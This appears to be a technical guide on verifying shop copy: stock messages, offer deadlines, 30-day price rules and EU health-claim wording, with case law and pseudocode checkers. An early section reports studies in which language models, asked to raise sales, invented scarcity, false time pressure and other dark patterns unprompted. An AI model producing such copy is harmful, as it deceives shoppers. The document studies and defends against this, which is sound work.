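All these rules assume the number comes from a stock system. *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) examined about 53,000 product pages from 11,286 shopping sites for manipulative text and found 632 low-stock messages on 581 sites. Of these messages, 49 gave no quantity.

The team revisited the sites every four hours for five days to find invented stock counts, and examined how the changing counts were generated. Seventeen sites used fabricated counts. Sixteen of them lowered the number on a fixed schedule, and one drew a random number each time the page loaded. Eight of the 17 used third-party scripts, such as the Shopify plug-in Hurrify.

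Seventeen of 632 is under 3%, but this is a minimum. The team excluded counts that never changed during the five days because it considered them unlikely to be deceptive, but a shop can also invent a number and never change it. The crawler also had no access to stock systems or delivery schedules, so it could not detect cases where the count was accurate but 200 more packs were on the way. Mathur and colleagues also describe how 6pm.com told visitors "You just missed it" about products that had been out of stock for days.

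A language model can invent scarcity without any special script. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2025), Krauß, McGill and colleagues had people use ChatGPT to build pages for a fictitious shop that sold its own shoe alongside well-known brands. heise online's *Generated online stores* reports that requests for a plain catalogue and a newsletter form led to eight manipulative patterns in total. When the task also included promoting the shop's own shoe and increasing newsletter sign-ups, the total was 103, although nobody had asked for false claims.

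The researchers then repeated the sales task with three models and counted 30 patterns from GPT-4o, 22 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and five from Gemini 1.5 Flash. All three sometimes added false time pressure, and GPT-4o's output also included claims of high demand and low availability. The shop was fictitious, so no actual stock levels supported those claims. The totals also count fake reviews and price comparisons, so they don't measure how often each model produced false scarcity claims.

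*Deception at Scale* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test that varied the instructions more systematically. Four models each wrote 15 kinds of shop component, such as a basket or a deal banner, under three sets of instructions. Six attempts at each combination gave 1,080 components. Designers then checked these by hand for deceptive features, using both the pages and the models' explanations of their designs.

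| Instructions | Components with a deceptive feature |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 52.5% |
| Usability goals | 46.7% |
| Business goals, such as higher sales and conversion | 68.3% |

All 72 deal banners contained at least one deceptive feature, but most of the features in the study were unrelated to stock. About 63% were visual or informational, such as a missing privacy notice or button colours chosen to create urgency. Only 14% were in the social pressure and scarcity group, compared with 91% in the older crawl of human-made shops. Differences in method probably explain part of that gap, because the crawl searched only for text and would have missed most uses of colour.

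Chen, Shen and colleagues also tested whether better instructions would help, using two of the models and six kinds of component. Telling the models to avoid deceptive design reduced the share of affected components from 54.2% to 48.6%. A list of human values, including informed consent and users' economic interests, reduced it to 38.9%. With 72 components per condition, the differences were not statistically significant, and the models are older than those a shop would use today. Even with the list of values, more than a third of the components were affected, so a shop can't rely on instructions alone to keep invented stock messages off its pages.

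## Deadline statements and offer data

The stock system can confirm "Only 14 left" when a reader sees it, but "Offer ends Sunday at 23:59" is a promise that the price will be higher on Monday. A shop can end the offer on schedule and still break that promise by starting a new offer at the same price.

Suppose the offer on the magnesium tablets ends on Sunday at 23:59, as advertised. At midnight a new offer called "Magnesium Week" begins, again at €18 and ending the following Sunday at 23:59. The copy matched every field of the first offer, but it still misled a reader who hurried to buy on Saturday, because the tablets cost no more on Monday. A verifier that compares the copy only with the first offer can't detect this, because the second offer is what made the deadline misleading.

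Readers take a deadline to mean that they will pay more if they wait. That is true only if the price goes up when the offer ends and stays up for a while. The shop controls its own prices, so it can make the statement true by not renewing the offer.

It also matters when the shop decided to renew. If Magnesium Week was already in the promotion calendar when the first advertisement appeared, the deadline was false from the start. If the shop decided on it only on Monday morning because sales had been poor, it broke a promise it had meant to keep. The reader who hurried is no better off in the second case, but the law may treat the seller differently.

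### Emma Sleep's timers

The mattress seller Emma Sleep renewed its offers in this way for about two years. The CMA opened an investigation in November 2022 and went to court in October 2024, according to the CMA's *Emma Group* case page. On 22 May 2026, the High Court in London approved a settlement in which Emma admitted breaking consumer law.

The law firm TLT's *CMA secures High Court Order against Emma Sleep over misleading sales promotions* (2026) reports that a general discount claim appeared on Emma's website every day from 13 January to 31 October 2022, and again from 1 December 2022 to 2 March 2024. Emma presented these discounts as limited in time, but they ran for a total of 750 days. When the countdown timers next to the claims reached zero, the same promotion or a very similar one reappeared. Gowling WLG's *Misleading sales practices* reports that, in the CMA's view, the timers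 also restarted when a visitor refreshed the page.

Lewis Silkin's *UK consumer law revolution* (2026) lists Emma's undertakings to the court, which are specific enough to program. Emma's timers must name the products they apply to, state what happens when they reach zero, and end when the promotion ends. Emma may not use a timer if the same or a substantially similar promotion runs within 28 days of its expiry, or 21 days for Black Friday sales. These terms bind only Emma, and UK law has no general 28-day rule, but other shops could use the figure as a starting point.

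A test for whether offers are "substantially similar" is harder to program. The High Court's later judgment on Emma's price comparisons, *Competition and Markets Authority v Emma Matratzen GmbH & Ors* (2026), quotes internal guidelines directing staff to give shoppers reasons to believe in "a unique sales opportunity", such as an Easter sale or an Emma birthday sale. The judge didn't accept this as proof of an intention to deceive, because a seller with a good deal may fairly draw attention to it. But a program can't compare offers by name, because an Easter sale and a birthday sale at the same price are the same offer to someone who wants a mattress.

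### The bans in the UK and the EU

Since 6 April 2025, the UK's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* has banned false statements that a product, or particular terms, will be available only "for a limited time". The ban applies when the seller aims to get an immediate decision and deprive consumers of the time to make an informed choice. The earlier UK rule required a "very limited time", as does the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. According to TLT, lawyers generally took the older wording to cover only explicit pressure such as "Hurry, offer ends tomorrow". The new wording more easily covers a deadline a week away, like the one for the tablets.

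Under the regulations that governed the Emma case, the tablet seller would have a weak defence in saying that the first offer did end on Sunday, because a presentation could be misleading "even if the information is factually correct". The regulations could also apply when a shopper bought nothing. Both sides in that case accepted that clicking on a product description or adding a product to the basket was a decision the law protected.

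The CMA can now decide for itself whether a firm has broken these rules, and fine it up to 10% of its global turnover. As of June 2026, it had open cases against Wayfair and Appliances Direct over time-limited discounts.

In January 2023, the European Commission and national authorities published a sweep of 399 online shops and reported fake countdown timers on 42 of them. Such counts depend on how long the inspectors watch. Inspectors can see within a minute that a timer restarts when the page reloads, but they need at least a week to see that a sale returns every Monday.

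### The offer object

A single end-date field can't prevent the Magnesium Week problem. The shop needs an offer object, a stored record of the whole promotion that the price system, the web page and the copy generator all read. If the shop is in Berlin, it might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Products | Magnesium tablets |
| Start | Monday, 00:00, Berlin time |
| End | Sunday, 23:59, Berlin time |
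| Price during the offer | €18 |
| Price afterwards | €24 |
| Block on similar offers | 28 days after the end |
| Version | 1 |

Before the copy generator may mention a deadline, a program checks three conditions:

```
may_state_deadline(offer):
    offer.end is fixed
    and offer.price_after > offer.price
    and no similar offer is scheduled
        within 28 days after offer.end
```

Once the first reader has seen the deadline, the program locks these fields, and the promotion calendar rejects any similar offer until the 28 days are over. If the shop wants to keep selling at €18, it can advertise that price without a deadline. Endlessly renewing the offer would also undermine the discount, because the shop would hardly ever charge €24.

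The program has to work out what each product would cost under a new offer. A site-wide promotion of 25% off brings the magnesium tablets back to €18 even though it isn't specific to them, and a voucher code can do the same. The shop might treat an offer as similar if it gives at least half of the earlier saving, which for the tablets means any price of €21 or less. That cut-off is arbitrary, and a shop could get around it by charging €21.50.

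Under this rule, the current offer on the tablets may be a renewal. The lowest price in the 30 days before it was €19. If that price came with a deadline that passed less than 28 days before the current offer began, the program should have blocked the current offer. The product record contains only the lowest price, not its dates, so nobody can check this. The shop therefore has to keep offer objects after the offers end.

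A 28-day block also doesn't suit every product equally. The High Court accepted evidence that British customers buy a mattress every seven or eight years and can afford to wait for a good deal, so a sale that returns after five weeks gives them little reason to hurry. Someone who has run out of magnesium tablets is less likely to wait that long, so a deadline can be meaningful even if the offer returns a month later.

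### Timers and time zones

A countdown timer should calculate the time left by subtracting the server's current time from the end of the offer. Many false timers instead start a fixed countdown whenever someone opens the page. The difference is easy to see with two visitors on Sunday evening:

| Visitor arrives | Timer from the offer's end | One-hour timer for each visitor |
|---|---|---|
| 20:00 | 3 h 59 min | 1 h |
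| 23:00 | 59 min | 1 h |

A countdown based on the visitor's own clock is unreliable, because a phone that runs ten minutes slow would show ten extra minutes. A shop can honestly show a personal timer if the offer itself is personal, such as a welcome voucher that expires 24 hours after the shop issues it. The server then has to store each voucher's end time and reject the voucher after that time, and the same customer shouldn't be able to get another one by deleting cookies.

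When the timer reaches zero, the price has to change in the checkout as well as on the page. If the price system updates only at 02:00, the tablets will stay at €18 for two hours after the deadline. The shop also has to decide whether "23:59" includes the last minute. An order at 23:59:30 should get the lower price, so it is safest to store the end as midnight and display 23:59.

A written deadline needs a time zone, unlike a countdown timer, which ends at the same instant everywhere. Sunday at 23:59 in Berlin is 22:59 in London, so a London reader who takes 23:59 as local time could miss the offer. The web page can convert the time for each reader, but an e-mail generally can't, so it should state "23:59 Berlin time". Clock changes can cause a similar error. German clocks go back an hour on the last Sunday in October, and a program that subtracts Saturday 12:00 from Sunday 23:59 that weekend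 will get 35 hours and 59 minutes, which is an hour too few.

### Subject lines in Washington State

Deadlines in e-mails carry a particular legal risk in the US state of Washington. The state's Commercial Electronic Mail Act, an anti-spam law from 1998, bans false or misleading information in the subject lines of commercial e-mails to its residents. Two shoppers sued the clothing retailer Old Navy over subject lines announcing the end of a 50% discount that they alleged continued for days afterwards. A federal court asked the state's highest court whether the ban covered any false information or only attempts to hide that an e-mail was an advertisement.

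In *Brown v. Old Navy, LLC* (2025), a majority of the Washington Supreme Court chose the broader reading. Justice Madsen dissented, arguing that the legislature had wanted to stop disguised advertisements and that general consumer law already dealt with false advertising. The court settled what the law means but did not decide whether Old Navy had broken it.

The majority treated the duration of a promotion as a fact, but "Best Deals of the Year" as puffery, which doesn't become false when a better sale comes along. A checking program can make the same distinction by testing "ends Sunday" against the offer object and accepting "our best deals" without a check. The court also said that judges should look at the subject line alone, so a shop can't rely on the body of the e-mail to correct the subject line.

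Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *CEMA-ingly Endless Litigation*, counted 105 suits under the law in the year after the decision. Their account is partisan, because they defend retailers in more than a dozen of the suits and campaigned to change the law, but the damages they calculate explain the rush to sue. Plaintiffs can claim $500 per e-mail without proving any loss, so one message to 5,000 recipients could cost the sender $2.5 million. Costco later settled a suit over offers such as "5 days only" for $14 million, according to Kelley Drye's *Costco Agrees To Pay $14M To End A CEMA Subject Line Lawsuit* (2026). With about 3.5 million recipients, that is roughly $4 each before costs.

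The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2274* (2026) cut the minimum damages to $100 for suits begun on or after 11 June 2026. The sender is now liable only if it knew that the subject line was false or misleading, or if the circumstances imply that it knew. If Magnesium Week was already in the calendar when the e-mail went out, the shop's own data could be evidence that it knew.

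In late September 2026, a federal appeals court had yet to decide whether these suits can proceed in federal court and whether national anti-spam law overrides the state rule, and a judge had put several cases on hold (Riley, 2026, *Home Depot, Keurig Spam Suits Paused For 9th Circ. Ruling*). On 16 October, federal rulings in three other suits found no concrete harm to the recipients, but the retailers can still face damages in state court (Legal 500, 2026, *NO HARM?*).

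### The states of an offer

The Old Navy shoppers complained of four kinds of subject line: those that understated how long an offer would last, advertised an old offer as new, said an offer was ending when it wasn't, or announced a false extension. A shop can guard against all four by assigning each offer a state and restricting the wording allowed in each state.

| State | Condition | Wording allowed |
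|---|---|---|
| Draft | A field is missing | Nothing about the offer |
| Scheduled | All fields are fixed, with no similar offer in the 28 days before or after | "€18 from Monday" |
| Running | The start has passed | "€18 until Sunday, 23:59" |
| Last day | It is Sunday | "Ends today at 23:59", with a timer |
| Extended | The shop has moved the end for a recorded reason | "Extended to Monday, 12:00", without a timer |
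| Ended | The end has passed | "This offer has ended" |

Vague phrases need a definition too. A federal court let a suit against the cosmetics chain Ulta go ahead because subject lines such as "ending soon" may be misleading, as The Fashion Law's *Washington's Email Law is Turning Retail Marketing Into a Legal Minefield* (2026) reports. The shop in the table above could allow "ending soon" only on the last day of an offer.

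Extending a deadline breaks the promise to everyone who hurried to meet it, so extensions should be rare. A checkout failure on Sunday evening that kept customers from ordering would be a good reason for one, but poor sales would not.

Extending a deadline also makes queued messages wrong. Suppose the checkout fails at 17:00 on Sunday and the shop moves the deadline to Monday at noon, but a reminder with the subject line "Ends today at 23:59" is scheduled for 18:00. Each message should carry the version number of the offer it was written from. When the extension changes the offer from version 1 to version 2, the mail system holds back every message that still carries version 1. It has to repeat this check for each batch, because a large mailing can take hours and the offer can change in that time.

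The subject line should give the date the offer ends, because "Ends today" would be wrong for anyone who opens the reminder on Monday, even if the offer isn't extended. The shop can set phone notifications to expire when the offer ends, so that a phone that was off all weekend won't show the reminder on Monday morning.

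## Price and discount statements and the price history

The offer object for the magnesium tablets lists a price of €18 during the offer and €24 afterwards. A copy generator will readily turn these two fields into "€18 instead of €24", but neither field records what the shop charged in the past. Copy about prices can make four kinds of statement, and each needs different data.

| Statement | Example | Data needed |
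|---|---|---|
| Current price | "€18" | Price field at the moment of display |
| Total price | "€18, no extra fees" | Price plus every fee the buyer can't avoid |
| Saving against an earlier price | "€18 instead of €24" | Every price the shop has charged, with dates |
| Comparison with another party's price | "€18, recommended price €26" | The recommendation, or competitors' prices, with evidence that shops charge them |

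The shop needs a price log with a dated entry for every change. If it overwrites the price field each time, it has no earlier price to compare with €18. The magnesium record contains the €19 low, but somebody had to work that out from older prices.

### Fees the price field leaves out

If the shop adds an unavoidable €3 at checkout, "€18" matches the price field but the buyer pays €21. Brett (2026), in *The Ad Standard*, reports that the US car dealer Greenway Auto Group settled a lawsuit by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) over advertised prices thousands of dollars below what it charged. According to the FTC, Greenway added mandatory fees, packages and penalties in over 92% of transactions. Greenway agreed to advertise the actual price, excluding only government-required charges.

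The FTC and two states have also sued the contact lens seller Lens.com, alleging that it advertised low prices and then added mandatory "Taxes & fees" (Mondaq, *The Ad Standard*, 2026). A check against the price field would miss mandatory fees that are stored only in the checkout system.

Fees that depend on order size are harder to handle. Omnilex (2025), a legal database, reproduces a German Federal Court decision about a handling fee on orders under €29. One argument against including the fee in the product's price was that buyers could avoid it by ordering more. Someone who wants a single €18 pack of tablets would still pay it, so it is safest to state the fee and the threshold next to the price.

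### The lowest price in 30 days

Better Regulation's *Article 2 Amendments to Directive 98/6/EC* (2020) gives the text of the EU rule, Article 6a. A seller who announces a price reduction must state the prior price, which means the lowest price the seller applied in a period of at least 30 days before the reduction. Suppose the log for the magnesium tablets looks like this:

| Days before the reduction | Price |
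|---|---|
| 30 to 21 | €24 |
| 20 to 14 | €19 |
| 13 to 1 | €24 |

The saving is (24 − 18)/24 = 25% when calculated from the last price before the reduction, but only (19 − 18)/19, or about 5%, when calculated from the 30-day low.

Sellers must calculate an advertised percentage discount from the lowest price of the previous 30 days, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *A price reduction announced in an advertisement* (2024). The court ruled against the method used by the German discounter Aldi Süd, which calculated its percentages from the last price and put the 30-day low in small print. Aldi Süd advertised bananas at €1.29, marked "-23%" from €1.69, but the 30-day low was also €1.29, so there was no reduction under the court's rule.

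The ruling also covers phrases that stress an advantageous price, such as Aldi's "price highlight". A copy generator can therefore announce a price reduction without writing a number, and a check for only percentages and crossed-out prices will miss it.

A German appeal court, the Oberlandesgericht Nürnberg (2025), prohibited a coffee advertisement that closely parallels the tablets example. A shop advertised coffee at €4.44 as "-31%" from €6.49, although the 30-day low was €4.49 and the saving was only about 1%. The lower court had accepted this because a footnote gave the low and the wording of the German rule didn't specify what the percentage had to refer to. The German Federal Court has since required sellers to state the low unambiguously, clearly and comprehensibly, according to Wichering (2025). Adding "30-day low: €19" in a footnote would not make "€18 instead of €24" lawful.

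If the offer on the tablets ends on Sunday and the shop immediately announces a new one at €18, the lowest price in the previous 30 days is also €18, so the saving is zero. ECC Netherlands' *Price discounts in ads* explains that the sale price must be below that 30-day low. The 28-day break from the deadline rule is slightly too short, because the last two days of the old offer still fall within the 30 days. After a full 30 days at €24, the shop could advertise the €18 price as 25% off.

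If the seller instead extends the same offer, the reference price would remain €19, because Article 6a counts back from the start of the reduction. A program that counts back from today would include the €18 price in its window on the second day of the offer and wrongly calculate that there was no saving.

### Exceptions and national rules

Article 6a allows member states to set different rules for perishable goods and for products that have been on the market only a short time. ACM's *Guidelines regarding price indications and comparisons* describe the Dutch rules. For food that spoils quickly, the seller may use the price immediately before the reduction. For a product on sale for less than 30 days, the seller may use the lowest price in a reasonable period it chooses, if it states the period.

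The Netherlands also allows a seller that lowers a price in steps to keep the original reference price for up to three months, provided the price doesn't rise in between. If the tablets went from €18 to €17 during the offer, the shop could still use €19 as the reference price and advertise a saving of about 10%.

Required wording also varies by country. The trade association EuroCommerce (2024), which objects to these differences, reports that Poland requires a label saying that the figure is the lowest price in the last 30 days before the reduction, while in some countries a lower price in red is enough to indicate a reduction. German courts have not required a label like Poland's, according to *4 Jahre Streichpreisregelung* (2026) by bevh, the German e-commerce association. A shop that sells in several countries therefore needs a template for each.

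Some products have no usable price history. In a case before the Landgericht Heilbronn (2026), Lidl had advertised a set of carabiner hooks at €2.99, with "-25%" and a crossed-out €3.99, but its shops hadn't offered the set in the previous 30 days. For such a product, the safest copy gives only the current price.

### A genuine former price

The US has no federal 30-day rule. Under the FTC's *Guides Against Deceptive Pricing* (eCFR, 1967), a former price must be one at which the seller openly offered the product, in good faith, for a reasonably substantial and recent period. The guides give the example of a retailer who normally sells a pen for $7.50, raises the price to $10 for a few days and then advertises "Were $10, Now Only $7.50!" The bargain is false even though the pen really was priced at $10 for those few days.

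In the log above, the tablets cost €24 on 23 of the 30 days, so an American shop with the same history might well be allowed to claim 25% off. If it had charged €19, then €24 for only three days, then €18, its offer would look like the one for the pens. A program can count the days, but the guides don't specify how many are enough.

They also warn against trivial reductions, such as "Reduced to $9.99" when the former price was $10. "Sale!" alone could mislead customers about the size of a €1 saving on the tablets, which "5% less" would make clear.

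An Australian ruling of May 2026 went further than the EU's 30-day rule. The supermarket chain Coles had raised the prices of 245 products by at least 15%, usually for about four weeks, and then advertised reductions to prices that were still above the original ones. The court accepted that Coles had commercial reasons for the increases but found four weeks too short to establish a genuine earlier price, according to National Law Review's *Discount Or Deception?*. Twelve weeks would have been enough, though that figure seems to come from Coles's own pricing policy.

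A shop could raise the price of the tablets to €24 for 30 days just to advertise 25% off, and the percentage would still comply with the EU calculation. But ACM separately forbids artificially inflated prices, so the log should also record the reason for each increase.

### Recommended and competitors' prices

If the manufacturer recommends €26 for the tablets, "€18, recommended price €26" compares the offer with a price that this shop may never have charged. ACM requires an explanation of the term directly beside the price and evidence that other retailers actually charge it. The seller may cross out the recommended price or add a percentage only if that price is also the seller's own 30-day low. Substantial sales at the recommended price in the seller's area are likewise a test under the US guides. The shop therefore needs a dated survey of other shops' prices as well as the recommendation.

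German courts disagree about percentages based on recommended prices:

| Court and date | Advertisement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Düsseldorf, December 2025 | Red Bull, "-23%" from a recommended €1.29 | Forbidden |
| Cologne, May 2026 | Yoghurt at €0.33, "minus 58%" from a recommended €0.79 | Allowed |
| Heilbronn, June 2026 | Food, "AKTION -56%" from a recommended €0.89 | Forbidden |

In the Red Bull case, the Oberlandesgericht Düsseldorf (2025) upheld a judgment that shoppers would take the percentage as a cut in Aldi's own price, partly because the page carried a banner saying "up to -48%". According to bevh, the Cologne court thought the reference to the recommended price was easy to see. Both courts allowed a further appeal. The Landgericht Heilbronn (2026) ruled against Lidl less than three weeks after the Cologne decision, so a cautious shop in Germany would leave the percentage out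 for now.

Price comparisons with competitors need an equally clear label. The US bicycle seller Guardian Bikes advertised "40% off" beside a crossed-out price that was its competitors' price. After a review by the National Advertising Division, an industry self-regulator, the company agreed to disclose this, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *NAD Examines Advertiser's Pricing Claims* (2026).

### "Up to 70% off"

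A shop that reduces one product by 70% and 199 others by 5% can say "up to 70% off" and be literally correct. To check even the literal claim, a program has to calculate each product's saving from its own 30-day low. If the one product at 70% sells out, the claim becomes false, so the program should count only products in stock.

The shop can require a minimum share of products to be at or near the highest saving, so that the claim doesn't depend on a single item. A threshold of 10% would be arbitrary, but it would block the claim in this example.

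The Düsseldorf case suggests that a banner also affects how shoppers read every price below it. If the shop renews the offer on the tablets at €18 and the saving falls to zero, it should remove them from the "up to 70% off" page. A banner may be safer if it states which price the discount is measured against. The OLG Bamberg (2026) dismissed an action over "up to -66%" in a shopping app that explicitly compared prices with recommended prices.

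### Regional, personal and converted prices

ACM confirms that shops may charge different prices on different channels, so the log needs a separate history for each channel and country. If the shop runs a price experiment that shows €17 to a tenth of its visitors for one day, €17 is probably the 30-day low for that channel, and €18 no longer counts as a reduction.

The European Commission's guidance treats loyalty discounts, personalised discounts and conditional offers such as "30% off when you buy three" as exceptions, according to Mondaq's *New guidelines for price indications and comparisons*. A personal voucher for €16 therefore need not lower the general reference price, but an advertisement shown to everyone shouldn't promise €16.

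Brett reports that the US FTC has ordered nine companies, including Uber and Walmart, to explain how they use personal data to set prices. In August 2026, the FTC also proposed a policy on when using such data without disclosing it could break the law.

Changes in exchange rates can cancel out a price cut for buyers who pay in another currency. Suppose a Swedish page converts the euro price every day, and that price has dropped from €19 to €18. If the exchange rate has meanwhile gone from 10.4 to 11.0 kronor per euro, the price in Sweden has risen slightly, from 197.60 to 198 kronor. The log should therefore store the amount shoppers saw, in their own currency.

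A smaller pack causes a similar problem. If 60 tablets used to cost €19 and 50 now cost €18, the price per tablet has risen by about 14%. The European Commission's *Price Indication Directive* explains that EU law requires shops to show the price per unit of measurement as well as the selling price, but a discount sentence can draw attention away from the unit price. The program should treat the new pack size as a new product without a price history.

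### The permitted discount sentence

For the EU rule without national exceptions, a function can return the complete sentence or nothing:

```
discount_sentence(product, market):
    r = running reduction for product in market
    if r is missing: return none
    prices = all total prices in force in market
             during the 30 days before r.start
    if prices do not cover all 30 days: return none
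    low = lowest of prices
    now = current total price in market
    if now >= low: return none
    pct = round_down(100 * (low - now) / low)
    if pct < 1: return none
    return "{now}, {pct}% below our lowest price in the
            30 days before the reduction ({low})"
```

"In force" matters because a price set 40 days before the reduction may still have applied 30 days before it, and a search for price changes within the 30-day window would miss that price. Total prices include unavoidable fees, so the shop can't make the price look reduced by moving part of it into a fee.

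| Case | 30-day low | Total price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current offer | €19 | €18 | 5% |
| Current offer with a new €2 fee | €19 | €20 | None |
| New offer straight after this one | €18 | €18 | None |
| New offer after 28 days at €24 | €18 | €18 | None |
| New offer after 30 days at €24 | €24 | €18 | 25% |
| On sale for only 12 days | Incomplete | €18 | None |

When the function returns none, the copy may still give the price, but the generator must not add "price highlight" or "bargain" instead. When the function returns a sentence, the program can insert it like any other slot but must keep it whole. bevh reports that a Munich court rejected a 19% discount on an overview page because shoppers learned what it referred to only on the product page. Search platforms that combine headlines freely could likewise separate "Save 5%" from its reference price, whereas "€18 instead of €19"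 fits into one headline.

The shop should run the function whenever a page loads, but search advertisements and e-mails can outlast the price they quote. Because the shop decides when its prices change, it can prevent most of these errors by updating prices and advertisements in the right order. To raise a price, it should withdraw the old advertisements and wait until they have disappeared before making the change. To lower a price, it should change the price first and then the copy. It can't withdraw an e-mail, so it should either honour the quoted price until a stated date or leave the price out.

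## Health and efficacy statements and the approved-claims list

A shop can make a stated price true by charging it, but it can't decide what magnesium does in the body. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1924/2006* (2006) bans health claims about foods, including supplements like the magnesium tablets, unless the EU has authorised them and added them to a public list, which covers many ingredients. A health claim is anything that "states, suggests or implies" a link between a food and health, and even a picture can count as one.

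### What an entry contains

In 2008, the member states sent the European Commission lists of more than 44,000 claims, many of them duplicates. The list in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 432/2012* (2012) is far shorter. It leaves out claims about disease risk and children's development, which go through a separate procedure. The entry on magnesium and tiredness looks like this:

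| Column | Content |
|---|---|
| Nutrient, substance or food | Magnesium |
| Claim | "Magnesium contributes to a reduction of tiredness and fatigue" |
| Conditions of use | The food must be at least a "source of" magnesium |
| Restrictions and warnings | None |
| Scientific opinion | EFSA Journal 2010;8(10):1807 |
| Number in the list of proposed claims | 244 |

EFSA is the European Food Safety Authority, which assessed the evidence for each claim.

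The list has ten entries for magnesium, all with the same condition. One is "Magnesium contributes to normal muscle function", which the sample advertisement uses word for word. None of the ten mentions sleep, so no entry supports generated copy that says "magnesium for better sleep".

Some entries have conditions that a program can't check from the ingredients alone. For the claim that melatonin shortens the time it takes to fall asleep, the food must contain 1 mg per portion, and the seller must tell consumers to take that amount close to bedtime. One claim about carbohydrate solutions applies only to products for trained adults doing long, intense exercise. A shop's copy of the list therefore needs fields for the minimum amount, the intended users and any text that must accompany the claim. It also needs a version date, because the Commission had amended the list 16 times by August 2025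 and removed an entry in 2024.

### The minimum amount

A food is a "source of" a mineral if it contains a significant amount. *Regulation (EU) No 1169/2011* (2011) gives a daily reference value of 375 mg of magnesium for adults and, as a rule, treats 15% of that as significant:

0.15 × 375 mg = 56.25 mg

The tablets contain 100 mg per daily dose, or about 27% of the reference value, which is well above the minimum.

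The regulation applies the 15% threshold to 100 g of a food, or to one portion if the package holds only one. This suits bread better than tablets, because a 1 g daily dose with only 1 mg of magnesium would pass when 100 g of the tablets contains 100 mg. But the European Parliament and Council's rules on claims also require a significant amount in the quantity that people can reasonably be expected to consume, so the shop should use the daily dose.

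The wording around the claim can change that dose. If the daily dose is two tablets but the copy says "just one tablet a day", a reader who follows the copy gets 50 mg, which is below the minimum. "High in magnesium" requires twice the minimum, or 112.5 mg. Two tablets provide only 100 mg, but a generator could easily add the phrase as if it were harmless praise.

The authorities can also ask the seller for data to justify the claim, including the evidence behind the figure of 100 mg.

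### What counts as the same meaning

Sellers may reword an authorised claim if the new wording means the same to consumers, and the same conditions of use apply. The UK Department of Health's *General Principles on Flexibility of Wording for Health Claims* (2012) sets out what experts from 17 European countries agreed about such changes. The Food Safety Authority of Ireland (FSAI) gives further examples in a consultation text, *General Non-Specific Health Claims* (2026). The first two rows below come from the Department of Health and the other two from the FSAI.

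| Authorised claim | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| X contributes to the normal function of the immune system | "supports the normal function" | "optimises the normal function" |
| X contributes to the maintenance of normal skin | "contributes to supporting" | "contributes to promoting" |
| Biotin contributes to normal energy-yielding metabolism | "Energy support" | "Energy Booster" |
| Potassium contributes to normal muscle function | "Supports normal muscle function" | "Power your muscles" |

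General phrases such as "Energy support" also need an authorised claim next to them, or an asterisk that leads to one.

In everyday English, "supporting" and "promoting" are almost synonyms, so a language model that hasn't been given the guidance has little basis for accepting one and rejecting the other. The word "normal" must also stay. The FSAI's *Wording of Health Claims* treats "Calcium contributes to muscle function" as unacceptable because omitting "normal" changes the meaning.

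The claim also has to name the nutrient responsible. The Department of Health gives the example of a product with two fatty acids, DHA and EPA. Together they have an authorised claim for the heart, but only DHA has claims for the brain and vision. A sentence that credits both with all three benefits is misleading, even though all three appear in authorised claims. Language models often merge lists this way when condensing copy.

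Readers may judge a rewording differently from a regulator. A European research project, covered in Nutrition Insight's *Guidance on flexibility of health claim wordings needs revamp*, found that rewording a claim can help people understand it while barely affecting its perceived meaning. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) accepted "Omega 3" in place of "Docosahexaenoic acid" because more people know the term. But according to the ASA's *Health claims*, consumer research can only support an advertiser's argument, so a survey alone wouldn't establish that the shop's rewording is acceptable.

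### Matching free wording to an entry

Suppose the generator writes, "Worn out? Magnesium helps you feel less tired." A matching system could handle this as follows:

1. Isolate the health statement: "Magnesium helps people feel less tired."
2. Identify the nutrient and retrieve its ten entries.
3. Choose the entry with the closest meaning, the one on tiredness and fatigue.
4. Compare the conditions of use with the product record: 100 mg is more than 56.25 mg.
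5. Decide whether the statement and the entry mean the same.
6. Check the rest of the copy for required information and forbidden claims.

The last step matters because some claims are illegal regardless of what the entry contains. For example, the European Parliament and Council forbid claims that refer to an individual doctor's recommendation or to the rate of weight loss.

The fifth step is the hardest. Exact matching accepts only the authorised wording, so it blocks every exaggeration, but it also blocks harmless rewordings such as "Magnesium contributes to reducing tiredness and fatigue".

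Embeddings allow more freedom. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and a program usually compares two of them, *a* and *b*, by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. Texts on the same subject tend to score high even if one makes a much stronger claim. "Magnesium ends tiredness" names the same nutrient and complaint as the entry, so it could score 0.93, while a longer but faithful version scores 0.90 (both figures are invented). Any threshold that accepted the faithful version would then also accept the false one. Embeddings are therefore useful for finding the right entry in step three but unsafe for the decision in step five.

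Two-way entailment asks whether the copy follows from the entry and whether the entry follows from the copy.

| Copy | Follows from the entry | Entry follows from it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Magnesium plays a role in reducing tiredness and fatigue" | Yes | Yes | Passed |
| "Magnesium ends tiredness and fatigue" | No | Yes | Blocked: too strong |
| "Magnesium affects how you feel" | Yes | No | Blocked: too vague |
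| "Magnesium contributes to a reduction of tiredness" | Yes | No | Blocked, though harmless |

The shop needs to check whether the entry follows from the copy because the EU rule requires the two to have the same meaning. If it checked only that the copy was true, "affects how you feel" would pass. However, this check also blocks copy that merely leaves out "fatigue".

Two-way entailment can still produce false passes. A verifier may well treat "muscle function" and "normal muscle function" as equivalent, although the FSAI does not accept the shorter version. It may also pass "These tablets contribute to a reduction of tiredness and fatigue", which is a reasonable inference if the product data lists magnesium, but the claim is approved for the nutrient, not the product. A shop therefore needs fixed rules that keep "normal", make the nutrient the subject and reject verbs that regulators have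 refused. A person can review new wordings that pass these rules. Once the shop has stored an approved wording, later uses need only an exact match.

The system should compare each draft with the list entry, not with the last approved version. Otherwise "contributes to a reduction" could become "helps reduce", "reduces", "fights" and finally "beats" over successive revisions, because each change looks small enough to approve.

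### Six rewordings, from faithful to false

The following table grades six versions of the magnesium claim.

| Wording | What changed | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| "Magnesium plays a role in reducing tiredness and fatigue" | Only the phrasing | Faithful |
| "These tablets contribute to a reduction of tiredness and fatigue" | Nutrient to product | Close, but not allowed |
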